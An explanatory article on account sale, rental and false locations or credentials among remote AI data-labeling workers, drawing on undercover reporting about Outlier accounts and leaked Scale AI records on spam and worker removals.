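# Account fraud, false locations and false credentials among remote AI labeling workers

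## How remote labeling work is given out and what an account is

AI companies train and test their language models partly on material that people are paid to produce, such as questions designed to make a model fail, judgments about which of two answers is better, and scores against a list of criteria. Many of these people are independent contractors who work from home and get their work through an account on a website. Account fraud means that the person doing the work is not the account's owner or has misstated their country, native language or profession. This matters to AI companies because they select workers partly by who they are, and to workers because the selection rules determine who can work and how much they are paid.

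### From the lab to the worker

An AI lab usually buys this work from a vendor, a company that finds workers, tests them, hands out tasks and pays. One vendor, Mercor, describes itself as a two-sided marketplace that bills AI labs and pays independent contractors across dozens of countries (Mercor, 2026). *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91 percent came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another vendor, Scale AI, runs two labeling platforms, the websites where workers receive tasks. It launched Remotasks in 2017 to build a global pool of workers, according to the Pulitzer Center. Outlier, launched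 in 2023, concentrates on language models and names OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as companies whose AI its contributors train.

*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research center, which found that almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some vendors employ people in offices. A worker at Sama in Nairobi told Arends that she checked in for each night shift with a biometric scan. Outlier and its competitors contract with individuals who work from home, so the vendor sees an account rather than the person using it.

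Labeling workers and the AI labs that use their work know little about each other. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors of Outlier and its competitors. Outlier's clients and projects went by code words such as Cabbage Patch or Jellyfish Rubrics, and most workers did not know whose model they were training. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) gives customer confidentiality as the reason for keeping Remotasks a separate platform. A lab therefore depends largely on the vendor's records to find out who rated its model's answers.

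The tasks take a few standard forms. Outlier asks workers to write a question from their own field that the model will answer incorrectly, and then to write the correct answer. Other tasks involve comparing answers. A contractor in India told AlgorithmWatch that he compared two models' responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a model to give answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers also write and apply rubrics, which are lists of criteria a good answer should meet, to make grading more uniform. A worker whose judgments are used to train or evaluate a model is called a rater.

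The number of people who do this work is hard to estimate because the headcounts come from the vendors' own promotional pages. In 2026 Outlier advertised more than 900,000 verified experts in 52 countries and over $600 million paid out, though the same page also gives a figure of 9,000,000 experts, perhaps by mistake. An earlier Outlier advertisement, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, put the network at over 700,000. Mercor claims to have more than 5 million domain experts and to pay out $4 million a day. Prolific, a rival of the older vendor Appen, repeats Appen's own figure of over 1 million workers in 200 countries.

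Far fewer people appear to earn money from the work. Alongside its figure of 5 million, Mercor lists a news item about "tens of thousands" of professionals earning an average of more than $95 an hour. Outlier's general manager, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, also spoke of tens of thousands of paid contributors in a year. Vendors can also count only accounts, so their totals are inflated when one person holds five accounts and lowered when a family shares one.

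### The life of an account

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a worker signing up typically enters a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, and adds identity documents, tax details and a payment method. Outlier (2025) describes its own process in an interview with the engineer who built its onboarding system. Software extracts skills from the worker's résumé, compares them with a LinkedIn profile, and looks for supporting evidence such as a GitHub or Google Scholar page or an academic email address. The worker then selects up to ten skills and demonstrates them in short video assessments. Persona, an identity-verification service, checks the worker's ID, which must be unexpired and from the country where they are working. Outlier estimates that onboarding takes 30 to 60 minutes of active effort, plus a wait of up to two days.

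These steps admit the worker to the platform but not yet to paid tasks. Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* describe a second stage, project qualification, in which the worker studies a project's guidelines and completes assessment tasks. Surge AI has also let its clients set an exam that labelers must pass before starting. Platforms that recruit experts often screen applicants through a video interview with an AI avatar. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants.

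Workers are not paid for much of the preparation. A British contractor told AlgorithmWatch that over three months at Outlier he had done about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Anyone who buys an account that has passed these stages benefits from the unpaid time someone else spent on it. Sellers advertise such accounts as "ready to task".

Even then, work comes and goes. Outlier tells applicants that a project opens when a customer needs a particular kind of data and ends when the customer has enough. A communications specialist told Bianet that after her project tripled its workforce, her billed hours fell from twenty a week to three in total over her last two weeks. Shortages of work like this give a worker an obvious reason to want a second account.

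Outlier pays weekly through PayPal, bank transfer or the digital wallet AirTM. Payment can tie an account to a country as firmly as an ID does. On Alignerr, another labeling platform, workers paid through the payment company Stripe can connect only a bank account from the country on their verified ID.

Vendors may suspend a worker at any point, and the decision is sometimes hard to contest. One Outlier worker in India had earned roughly $20 to $30 when the company emailed him that he had breached its policy and suspended him. He told AlgorithmWatch that he received no proper reply and no money. In 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work*, a workers' group said that at least dozens of people had suddenly lost access to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's older crowdwork site, and that some had lost access to money they had already earned. Vendors generally allow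 one account per person, so a suspended worker's only permitted way back is an appeal.

An account links one person's name and documents to a country, a set of tested skills, a work history and a place to send money, and the login gives access to all of it. The vendor checks the person only at certain moments, so between checks anyone with the login can do the work.

### Why one person's account is worth something to another

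Vendors restrict who can work on some projects. Under Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024), generative AI projects are available only in certain countries, and the list can vary by project. A worker's ID determines their "Primary Country", the only country they may work from, and Outlier may pause an account used elsewhere. Some projects also require a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree.

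Vendors often don't say why they set these limits. A few come from export law. Scale AI, for example, bars people in countries under U.S. export restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. More probably come from customers' wishes. CrowdGen, Appen's labeling platform, tells workers that a diverse workforce helps its clients reduce bias in their data, which works only if the workers are who and where they say they are. Surge AI once used its workers' location as a selling point, contrasting itself with competitors that used "low-skilled labelers in third world countries".

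But location is a poor measure of ability. The job in Outlier's *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?* pays up to $20 an hour for reading, writing and evaluating Simplified Chinese, and it is open only to people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A native speaker in Singapore could presumably do it well but isn't allowed to apply.

Pay also varies by country. Outlier describes its rates as "aligned with local market rates", and Scale AI has said that its economists take local rent, healthcare and transportation costs into account. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern outside labeling, on a large general platform where people around the world compete for the same remote jobs. Where a worker lived accounted for over a third of the variance in wages. Wages tended to be higher in countries with higher GDP per capita,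 and differences in workers' characteristics did not explain this.

Differences in labeling pay among rich countries seem modest. An Outlier advertisement for English-language editors on the job board Mediabistro lists base rates of $16.07 in the United States, £13.30 in Britain, €14.60 in Ireland, $20.50 in Canada and about $26 in Australia and New Zealand, the last three countries' rates presumably in local dollars. According to AlgorithmWatch, the large gap is between Europe or the United States and the Global South.

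A mathematician in Nairobi using a Canadian's account would see projects closed to Kenya and earn Canadian rates for them. The Canadian, who may not want to do any labeling, can take a share of the pay for lending a name. Either rule alone, closing projects to some countries or paying less in some countries, would be enough to create demand for such accounts.

### The Remotasks withdrawals of March 2024

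A large group of trained workers lost access almost overnight when Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. The platform had become popular among young unemployed Kenyans, according to Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*. It told users there by email that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location". Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, gives 8 March as the effective date and found no specific reason in the email. Gold, a technology journalist summarizing an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reports that Scale AI also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month and blocked new sign-ups in several other countries, including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland.

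Many workers learned of the closure only when they tried to log in. According to Gold, citing Rest of World, a Scale AI spokesperson blamed the lack of warning on an administrative error and said the shutdowns were for "enhanced security protocols". That phrase could refer to account fraud, customers' demands about where their data goes, or something else.

Earlier trouble over payments makes fraud a plausible guess. Okinyi (2024), a former Remotasks worker, collected workers' testimony in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*. In December 2023, he writes, AirTM told workers that it was investigating money they had earned on Remotasks. It later froze their accounts, saying the funds were improperly obtained, and returned the money to Remotasks. On 9 March Remotasks permanently closed the workers' accounts. Its closure email had promised payment for completed work. Okinyi's interviewees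 regard the money as honest wages, and the paper does not show how many of them, if any, had broken a rule.

Whatever the motive, the withdrawal applied to whole countries, so people with years of good work on Remotasks lost access along with everyone else. Outlier offered no obvious way back. Kenyan taskers (people who work on someone else's account) told AlgorithmWatch that they had to get around its location blocking. Under Outlier's rules, the legitimate remedy was to move abroad and obtain a new government ID. Workers could apply to a different vendor, but that meant starting again with its tests and queues. AlgorithmWatch's reporters suggest that this history may explain why all six people who offered to work on their decoy account were Kenyan. Six replies in Facebook groups cannot establish that, but the explanation is consistent with the effect of the closure, which left people who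 knew the work unable to do it under their own names.

### Kinds of false account

Vendors often prohibit several practices together, though the practices differ in what they falsify. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which cover all of Scale AI's platforms, forbid sharing credentials, creating multiple accounts, buying or selling accounts, and misstating identity, location or experience. CrowdGen also forbids leasing accounts and requires workers to complete qualification tests on their own.

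| Practice | What happens | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | The account owner hands over the login for a price | The documents are genuine, but they describe the seller |
| Rental | The owner keeps the account, a tasker does the work, and they split the pay | The owner is real and can still answer an identity check |
| Sharing | Relatives or friends take turns on one account, sometimes without a fee | The owner does part of the work |
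| Multiple accounts | One person or team runs several accounts as if they were different workers | Every task may come from a competent worker |
| False location | The worker appears to be in a country where they are not | Name, documents and skills |
| False language or expertise | An impostor claims a native language, degree or profession | Name and country |
| Cheating on tests | The worker passes a qualification test with another person's help or answers | Name, country and sometimes the degree |

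These kinds of fraud often occur together. A Kenyan who rents a Spaniard's account also needs a false location, usually from a VPN or a residential proxy. A VPN routes traffic through a company's servers, while a residential proxy routes it through a household connection and is harder to recognize. The same person may still have every skill the profile lists. Rental also adds a link to the supply chain that neither the lab nor the vendor knows about, which AlgorithmWatch calls "chain lengthening".

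Not every breach of account rules involves deceit. Amazon Mechanical Turk tells its workers that duplicate accounts usually belong to people who left the site, came back and signed up again. It keeps the most active account and closes the rest, but Toloka threatens a permanent ban for having duplicate accounts. CrowdGen allows workers to subcontract if they get its agreement first.

A false identity also doesn't necessarily mean bad work. A tasker in Kenya who was working on a Canadian account told AlgorithmWatch that accounts were suspended for poor work, and that he lasted because his was good. He had an interest in praising his own work, but someone on a borrowed account does have a strong reason to avoid attention. Verified workers, including experts, may rush because they can lose all their pay for a task if they don't finish it before time runs out.

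How much a false identity damages the data depends on the task. Anyone who can follow a mathematical proof can check it, whoever wrote it. But if a lab asks whether a sentence sounds natural to someone who grew up speaking Yoruba, or whether a physician would accept a piece of advice, it is relying on the rater's background. A careful impostor can give a plausible wrong answer that no later reader will catch.

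## Undercover reporting on the sale and rental of accounts

People who sell labeling accounts advertise openly, mostly on Facebook, and reporters have learned about the trade by answering their ads. The most detailed investigation is AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by the journalist Michael Bird and the software engineer Nathan Schepers. They posed as a man willing to lend his identity, then as a buyer, and later as an account owner who wanted someone else to do his work.

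The article is undated but was probably published in 2025. AlgorithmWatch lists it after one of its own podcasts, released around the turn of 2024–25, and before a piece written in 2025. The article also describes Scale AI as a $13.8 billion company, which suggests that it came out before Meta's $14 billion investment in June 2025.

### Lending an identity

Bird and Schepers started with a Facebook group post by a man who promised more than $1,000 a week from remote work. He offered task-ready accounts with proxies and free training, and attached a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. People in that group and similar ones were trading CrowdGen, Prolific and Echolabs accounts.

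A link in the post led to a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", which had about 1,000 members and no apparent connection to Remotasks. The person running the group had a Kenyan phone number and claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines.

The reporters joined as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain with a Spanish phone number. "Felix", who had a Kenyan number, wrote to Bartolome first. He was looking for someone in Spain in whose name he could open an Outlier account, to use himself or possibly to sell. He asked for Bartolome's address and phone number and began the registration through a Spanish residential proxy. Outlier sent a text message to Bartolome's phone and then asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there and broke off contact.

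If Bartolome had gone ahead, the phone, address and ID in the application would all have been genuine and belonged to a willing resident of Spain, so checking them against each other would have revealed no contradiction. Felix would have needed Bartolome only when Outlier texted the phone or asked for a document.

But the reporters stopped before the hardest step, so they could not learn whether the account would have passed the ID check. Felix would still have had to pass Outlier's skill assessments and qualify for a project before earning anything.

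AlgorithmWatch also reports Felix's claim that he prepared ten false accounts a day for tasks. If he opened them all as he tried to open this one, he would need a different person's phone and documents each time. He offered no proof, and because he was recruiting, he had a reason to make his business sound well established.

### A purchase that delivered nothing

Bartolome next tried to buy an account. "Rehan", another contact with a Kenyan number, was offering EU accounts "in Indonesia and the Philippines", although neither country is in the EU. He said one account paid $35 an hour and asked $70 for it, including a proxy. He wanted the money through the cryptocurrency exchange Binance or through AirTM, which Outlier also uses to pay workers.

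Bartolome sent $70 on Binance to an account named "Escobar Crypto". Rehan then told him he needed a "fraud extension" for another $30. Bartolome paid, and Rehan asked for $50 more. Bartolome, who had spent $100, refused and never received a login.

Rehan's method is usually called advance-fee fraud. Each new charge is small compared with the income the buyer expects, and paying it seems better than losing what he has already sent. The buyer also has nobody to complain to, since Outlier forbids the purchase.

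Another member of the WhatsApp group noticed Bartolome's Spanish number and ID and invited him to join a credit card fraud involving a Spanish hypermarket chain. AlgorithmWatch writes in its introduction that criminal networks "are taking over" the management of work accounts, but concludes more cautiously that account managers and taskers may belong to such networks or be attached to them. The cautious claim fits the evidence better, because one swindle and one invitation to commit card fraud show that criminals use these groups but don't show that organized networks run them.

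### Advertising for taskers

In their second experiment, the reporters switched to recruiting. Posing as a Romanian named "Tudor", they advertised in a Facebook group for people to work on Outlier accounts in return for 40 percent of the earnings.

"Sanjib", from India, didn't want the work but offered to sell Tudor access to an Indian Outlier account for $25. AlgorithmWatch explains that few people want Indian accounts because they pay so little.

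The other six people Tudor spoke to were Kenyans looking for work. "Victor" said he trained language models on English-language Outlier accounts and could handle mathematics, chemistry and biology. As proof, he showed Tudor a Canadian account he had used the week before, which had no tasks that week. He called 40 percent "not bad", though he said the Canadian owner gave him 50.

"Jonathan", from Nairobi, specialized in mathematical problems and said he had worked on an Italian account until Outlier removed the project. He sent images showing dates, project names and the IP address of the Italian residential proxy he connected through. These images are the investigation's best evidence that someone was doing paid tasks on another person's account, because they tie specific projects and dates to a specific connection. However, images can be faked, and only Outlier could have checked them against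 its records.

"Mugo" offered a team of taskers who he said could manage accounts in mathematics, physics, chemistry and generative AI. He said he had no accounts left because Outlier had blocked 40 of them for fraud. He was sure that his proxies were not to blame, but could not work out what had given him away. If he was telling the truth, he had been presenting his team to Outlier as 40 separate workers.

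Mugo is a poor witness, since he also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, which had left Kenya. But his complaint fits the account of an American student in Germany who worked for Outlier. The student told the reporters that Outlier had begun to ban significantly more people and was investigating "scammer rings" on Facebook.

The Remotasks closure may explain why all six were Kenyan. Scale AI later acknowledged to AFP (2025) that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said that it had closed workers' accounts for breaking its internal rules and had paid for all completed tasks. If it is right about the rule-breaking, some Kenyans now looking for other people's accounts may have lost their own that way. The Kenyan Data Labelers Association, which was considering legal action, disputes that everyone was paid.

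The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, whether it was worried about taskers' links to criminals, and whether malicious outsiders could access sensitive material. A spokesperson did not answer directly. In a written statement, Outlier said that every contributor "must pass identity verification before accessing work" and that it had layered technical safeguards, including "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection". It also said it promptly investigated suspicious accounts and deactivated them "as necessary".

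Verification before work begins would not stop the arrangement Felix proposed, because a real Spaniard would be there to pass it. Outlier would then have to rely on behavioral signals to detect the tasker afterwards. It gave no figures for how often this works.

### Prices, shares and swindles

Rehan's hourly rate and Tudor's percentage give a rough idea of the earnings promised in this trade. If an account earns $35 in an hour, a tasker on a 40 percent share gets $14 and the owner gets $21 for lending a name. With the even split that Victor described, each would get $17.50. A buyer who pays $70 for an account and manages to collect everything it earns recovers the price after two paid hours.

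Neither number is reliable. The $35 comes from a man who delivered nothing. The reporters chose the 40 percent themselves, and although it drew replies, it may not be the going rate.

Actual pay can be far lower. AlgorithmWatch's separate investigation of working conditions describes a British contractor who started at $15 an hour. Other Outlier workers estimated what they earned once they counted unpaid training, meetings and other unpaid time. One in Portugal put it at around $4 an hour, one in the United States at less than $5 and one in Germany at $7. The same calculation at these rates gives much less attractive results:

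| Hourly earnings on the account | Tasker's 40 percent | Owner's 60 percent | Hours of work to recover $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 (Rehan's claim) | $14.00 | $21.00 | 2 |
| $15 (British contractor's starting rate) | $6.00 | $9.00 | 4.7 |
| $7 (estimate from Germany, unpaid time included) | $2.80 | $4.20 | 10 |
| $4 (estimate from Portugal, unpaid time included) | $1.60 | $2.40 | 17.5 |

Those hours may also take weeks to arrive. Victor's Canadian account was empty when he showed it to Tudor, and the student in Germany received tasks only once a week.

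Even so, $70 is suspiciously cheap. If Rehan really had an account that paid $35 an hour, he could rent it to a tasker who kept 40 percent of the pay. He would make $70 from less than three and a half hours of the tasker's work and still have the account. Selling it at that price makes sense only if he expects to lose it soon or doesn't have it at all.

Many sellers probably have no account to sell. A swindler has almost no costs, so he can ask whatever price brings in the most payments. Buyers who suspect this will pay only a fraction of what a working account is worth. For example, if an account would earn $700 (20 hours at $35 an hour) before Outlier closed it, a buyer who thinks one offer in ten is genuine should pay no more than $70. People with real accounts can't easily prove it to strangers, so they can't get a better price. They earn more by renting their accounts out, which leaves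 a larger share of the sale advertisements to swindlers.

Some accounts may be cheap because they are real but won't last. The person named on the documents may be able to take the account back, and Outlier may block it before the weekly payment. Repeated identity checks are a particular problem for buyers. A tasker who rents can get through a face check as long as the owner is willing to sit in front of the camera, but a buyer can't if the seller has disappeared. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that the European privacy group noyb filed complaints in October 2026 alleging that Outlier required workers to submit ID documents and face video and repeated the checks without explanation. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected noyb's allegations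 of illegal surveillance, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them.

For anyone who has a real account, renting it out therefore makes more sense than selling it, but renting requires trust on both sides. If the pay goes to the owner, a tasker who has worked for a week depends on a stranger to pass on the agreed share. The owner has let a stranger act under their name and may have handed over an address, a phone number and a copy of an ID.

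### Business Insider's count of Facebook groups

Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes the main findings of a Business Insider investigation into the extent of the advertising, published after Meta's investment in June 2025. The reporters found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to "real and fake AI training accounts", and sellers were also active on WhatsApp and Telegram.

After Business Insider alerted Meta, the company removed "about 40 groups and pieces of content" and said it was still investigating. That figure includes individual posts, so the number of groups removed may have been much smaller.

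The prominent labeling companies told Business Insider roughly what Outlier told AlgorithmWatch. They ban the resale of accounts and say they have safeguards against it. Internal documents cited by Business Insider show that Scale AI had nevertheless been struggling with fraudulent accounts for years.

Meta runs the site where sellers advertise and is one of the clients for whom Outlier's freelancers produce data. Bot Mutiny, again following Reuters, puts Meta's stake in Scale AI at 49 percent. The advertisements also break Meta's rules. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, which examines a similar trade in Facebook advertising accounts, notes that Facebook bans buying, selling or exchanging accounts.

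The number of groups is a poor guide to how many accounts change hands. AlgorithmWatch saw the same WhatsApp link under different profiles in different groups, so 100 groups could contain far fewer than 100 independent sellers. Nor can the groups' total membership be reliably compared with the more than 900,000 freelancers on Outlier. Multiplying 100 groups by the 1,000 members of "Remotask Accounts" would give 100,000 people, but that was a single WhatsApp group, nobody knows how large the Facebook groups were, and the same people probably join several. Some members want to buy accounts or find work, others are there to cheat them, and at least one membership belonged to a pair of reporters.

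### Measuring the trade

Undercover reporting is a good way to find out how people make these deals. AlgorithmWatch's reporters found that strangers will approach a man with Spanish documents unprompted, and that taskers will reply to an offer of 40 percent. They could not find out how much labeled data comes from traded accounts, which would require knowing how many offers are genuine, how long the accounts last, and how many tasks each receives.

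The reporters attempted one purchase and received nothing. Fifty attempts would give a rough estimate of how often sellers deliver, but would mean sending a lot of money to scammers.

Advertisements can also lead to an underestimate, because people whose arrangements work have reason to keep quiet about them. Relatives who share an account, for example, wouldn't appear in any Facebook group. In *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, Ukoh (2026) writes that Nigerian workers discreetly got around Outlier's location rules for months, until TikTok creators began to publish guides and show off their earnings. Outlier then tightened its ID checks and froze thousands of accounts, though the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for that number. Still, it is plausible that discreet users kept their accounts longer than those who boasted, until the publicity led Outlier to act against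 both.

The closest parallel is the trade in food delivery and ride-hailing accounts, where a company has also approved one person and someone else does the work. Fortune (2025) covered a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, on Facebook groups that traded Uber and DoorDash accounts. One post offered an Uber Eats account for rent from $65. Some groups had explicit names, such as "Doordash & Uber Account For Rent And Sell Group". Meta replied that it would remove whatever broke its rules, and later told Business Insider the same.

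A gig work specialist told AlgorithmWatch that couriers sometimes lend accounts for free to friends who have no legal right to work. Another expert said that in parts of South America a valuable account can serve almost as currency, and its owner may sell it to pay off a debt.

Researchers have measured the market for social media accounts much more systematically. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) identified 58 trading sites and chose the 11 where at least some sellers displayed the name of the account on offer. Their program recorded the price, seller and description of each offer. Between February and June 2024, they found 38,253 X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube accounts for sale, at a median asking price of $157.

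The asking prices totaled more than $64 million, or about $1,670 per account. Since that average is more than ten times the median, a minority of expensive accounts must make up most of the value. For 11,457 of the accounts, about 30 percent, the offer linked to the profile, so the researchers could examine the account and its posts. The study covers offers and asking prices, not completed sales.

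*How much does a TikTok account cost?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports an analysis of a single private WhatsApp group where sellers offered more than 2,000 TikTok accounts over five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235.

Rental works differently for social media accounts because they earn no wages for the owner and renter to split. DFRLab's *Internet marketers exploit Facebook ads to rent Facebook accounts in Ukraine* (2020) describes one Telegram channel that set a flat rate of $7.10 to $17.80 a month. The group behind it also paid people $1 for each new account they brought in. A labeling account can earn that monthly rent in about an hour, so its owner would rather take a percentage of the earnings.

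Nobody seems to have published a similar count for labeling accounts. Someone could record every offer and asking price from "Remotask Accounts" for five months, as Mantzarlis did for TikTok. Telling real accounts from invented ones would be harder, because an Outlier account has no public page like a TikTok account's and is visible only to Outlier and whoever has the login. A researcher could record Rehan's offer, but only Outlier could confirm whether his account existed, who had logged in to it, and how many tasks it had completed.

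## Leaked vendor records and statements by former workers

Scale AI knows which accounts it has closed and why, and some of its internal records have reached the press. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. published a report by Sam Blum, based on internal documents and interviews with former workers, about work Scale AI had done for Google. Business Insider obtained other records, including lists of workers Scale AI had removed or suspected. The accounts in these records existed and received tasks, which may not be true of accounts offered on Facebook.

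### The Bulba Experts project

According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, which summarizes the Inc. report, experts in various fields were supposed to do the work for "Bulba Experts", Scale AI's program for Google. Instead, contributors flooded the program with what internal documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were still paid because it was almost impossible to catch them all.

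It is unclear how long this lasted. Landymore writes of 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, but those dates are at least twelve months apart. AllMind AI's *Scale AI’s Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, a summary of the same report, gives only the dates. These are safer to use, since the 11 months may be a mistake or cover only part of the period.

A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees for some projects but that nobody verified them. "There were no background checks whatsoever," the manager said, adding that the workers often weren't native English speakers. A former contributor said the work often called for advanced degrees that many contributors didn't have.

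In Landymore's summary, the claims about degrees come from these two people, while the documents deal with spam. Techmeme's *Internal docs*, a one-line summary of the Inc. report, cites documents as evidence of a flood of shoddy work from "unqualified" contractors. But "unqualified" could mean either that they lacked the required degree or that they did the job badly.

If nobody asked for proof, some of these workers may never have lied. A worker could have honestly left the degree field blank and still been given expert tasks. In that case, Scale AI, not the worker, misled Google about who was doing the work. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, an essay on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's website, gives a similar account of the leak, saying that Scale AI marketed its programs as staffed by specialists while hiring en masse without proper vetting. It also accuses the company of deliberately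 mismatching workers with tasks to justify low pay. The statements in Inc. don't establish that motive, since hurried hiring for a very large customer could have caused the same mismatch.

The queue manager also recalled that Scale AI's Allocations team, which assigned contributors, once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, who then spammed "all of the tasks". The figure is a round number given from memory, and it may count accounts rather than people. A reviewer who sees 800 accounts submitting nonsense can't easily tell whether the cause is a hiring failure that let in 800 careless people or identity fraud by a few teams running dozens of accounts each, as the Kenyan tasker "Mugo" said he did.

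Some spammers used a VPN to come back after they were removed. A VPN hides only a person's location, so anyone whose account was closed would also have needed another account. Either Remotasks let these spammers register again with little proof of who they were, or they used accounts in other people's names. The queue manager's remark about background checks makes the first explanation more likely for that period. Outlier now says it verifies everyone before they start, so coming back may require someone else's documents.

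### Excluding whole countries

Scale AI also tried to reduce spam by excluding people based on where they lived. Inc. described memos and guidelines that called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Business Insider found the same practice in internal documents and, in a passage quoted by Briefly, reported that Scale AI barred users in some countries from projects "to curb cheating". This is better supported than the claims about degrees because two news organizations found it in company documents, although they may have seen some of the same ones.

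Kenya and Pakistan are on Inc.'s list of excluded countries. They are also among the countries where, Gold reports, Remotasks cut off its workers in March 2024, during the period Inc. describes. This overlap makes it more likely that account fraud was at least part of what Scale AI meant by "enhanced security protocols". It isn't conclusive, because barring a country from one project is a much smaller decision than closing a platform there.

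A country ban is easy to apply because the vendor already has a country on file for each account and doesn't have to judge anyone's work. But the ban misses workers who had already given a false country, so a Kenyan spammer on a Canadian account keeps the project while a Kenyan chemist who registered honestly loses it.

If the chemist now uses a VPN to continue the same work, Scale AI has a new case of VPN misuse from a country already suspected of cheating. Records of false locations are therefore partly a result of the vendor's own rules.

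### The lists of removed and suspected workers

An internal list described by Business Insider names 490 contractors whom Scale AI removed in 2023 for reasons including VPN use, multiple accounts and copied text. Records from 2024 name thousands of "suspected spammers" on a Google project. Other spreadsheets label workers as cheating, and some list workers whom the company banned by mistake.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which follows a June 2025 Business Insider report, says that Scale AI exposed sensitive information about thousands of its contractors in public Google documents, along with at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard.

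Scale AI staff compiled the lists for their own use, and the company had no obvious reason to invent cases, so the lists are good evidence of what it knew. By 2023 the company was aware of VPN use and multiple accounts and was removing people for both.

But without a count for each reason, the number of false identities among the 490 removals could be close to 490 or quite small. Workers may use a VPN to fake their location, but people also use VPNs for privacy or because an employer requires one. Copied text is a separate problem, since a chemist with a real doctorate, working under her own name, can paste in an answer from a website.

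The lists also can't show the rate of removals without the number of active workers. If Scale AI had 10,000 active workers that year, 490 removals would be 4.9 percent of them, and if it had 100,000, about 0.5 percent. Reuters's October 2026 figure of more than 900,000 Outlier freelancers can't be used as the total because it describes one platform three years later.

The company's 490 removals in 2023 and thousands of suspects in 2024 do not show that cheating grew, because the company only suspected the people in the second group. It may also have checked more carefully in 2024, or required less evidence before listing someone. A vendor that never checks for false accounts will have an empty list even if it has many of them.

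Because some bans were mistaken, being on a list doesn't prove guilt. Scale AI must have reviewed at least some decisions to find these errors, but wrongly banned workers whose cases nobody reopened would still be recorded as cheats. Detection tools may have caused some of the errors, since a wrong result could make an honest worker look like a spammer. Inc. reports that supervisors on the Google work were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to recognize text written by ChatGPT.

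Workers have complained publicly about such closures. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, says that hundreds of contractors followed the platform's rules and then lost their accounts and unpaid earnings without warning, explanation or appeal. Nobody has verified the number, and people caught cheating could sign too. But Scale AI's own records show that it has banned some workers by mistake, so at least some of these complaints are plausible.

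Poor work can also result from how a platform pays. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years with the Paris research collective DiPLab, says the platform offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes this to his interviews with workers. Even without sleeping, a worker would have just over seven minutes per task. Someone trying to earn the bonus could easily submit work that looks like spam while using their real name. Le Bonniec's findings concern Outlier in general, not the Bulba project.

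### Scale AI's reply

A Scale AI spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was "filled with so many inaccuracies, it's hard to keep track", but didn't identify any of them in the statement Landymore quotes. The spokesperson also said the documents showed that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

This reply is compatible with much of what the former workers said, because the queue manager described what contributors submitted and the spokesperson described what Google received. If workers submit 100,000 answers, 20,000 of them spam, and reviewers remove 90 percent of the spam and none of the good work, Scale AI can truthfully say that it removes spam before delivery. Google still receives 2,000 bad answers among 82,000, or about 2.4 percent.

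If Google paid for answers from people with particular degrees, the reply also doesn't show that it got them. A spam filter will catch gibberish, but it will usually let through a fluent, plausible answer about pharmacology from someone who never studied it.

An independent auditor could test the company's claim by having qualified readers grade a random sample of the answers Scale AI delivered for Bulba, without knowing who wrote them. The auditor would also need the account behind each answer, the date and reason for any removal, and the delivery date. These records would show whether work from accounts that Scale AI later closed had already gone to Google, and whether the company recalled it. To check the degrees, the auditor would need to ask the universities about a sample of the workers. Google's records of rejected work would also help.

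Google's behavior as a customer is weaker evidence. It stayed with Scale AI for more than a year after April 2024, which suggests that it found the data usable, or at least that it had no better supplier. It left just after Meta, one of its main competitors in AI, bought a large stake in Scale AI. That purchase would be reason enough to leave, though AllMind AI thinks that the spam probably contributed to the split.

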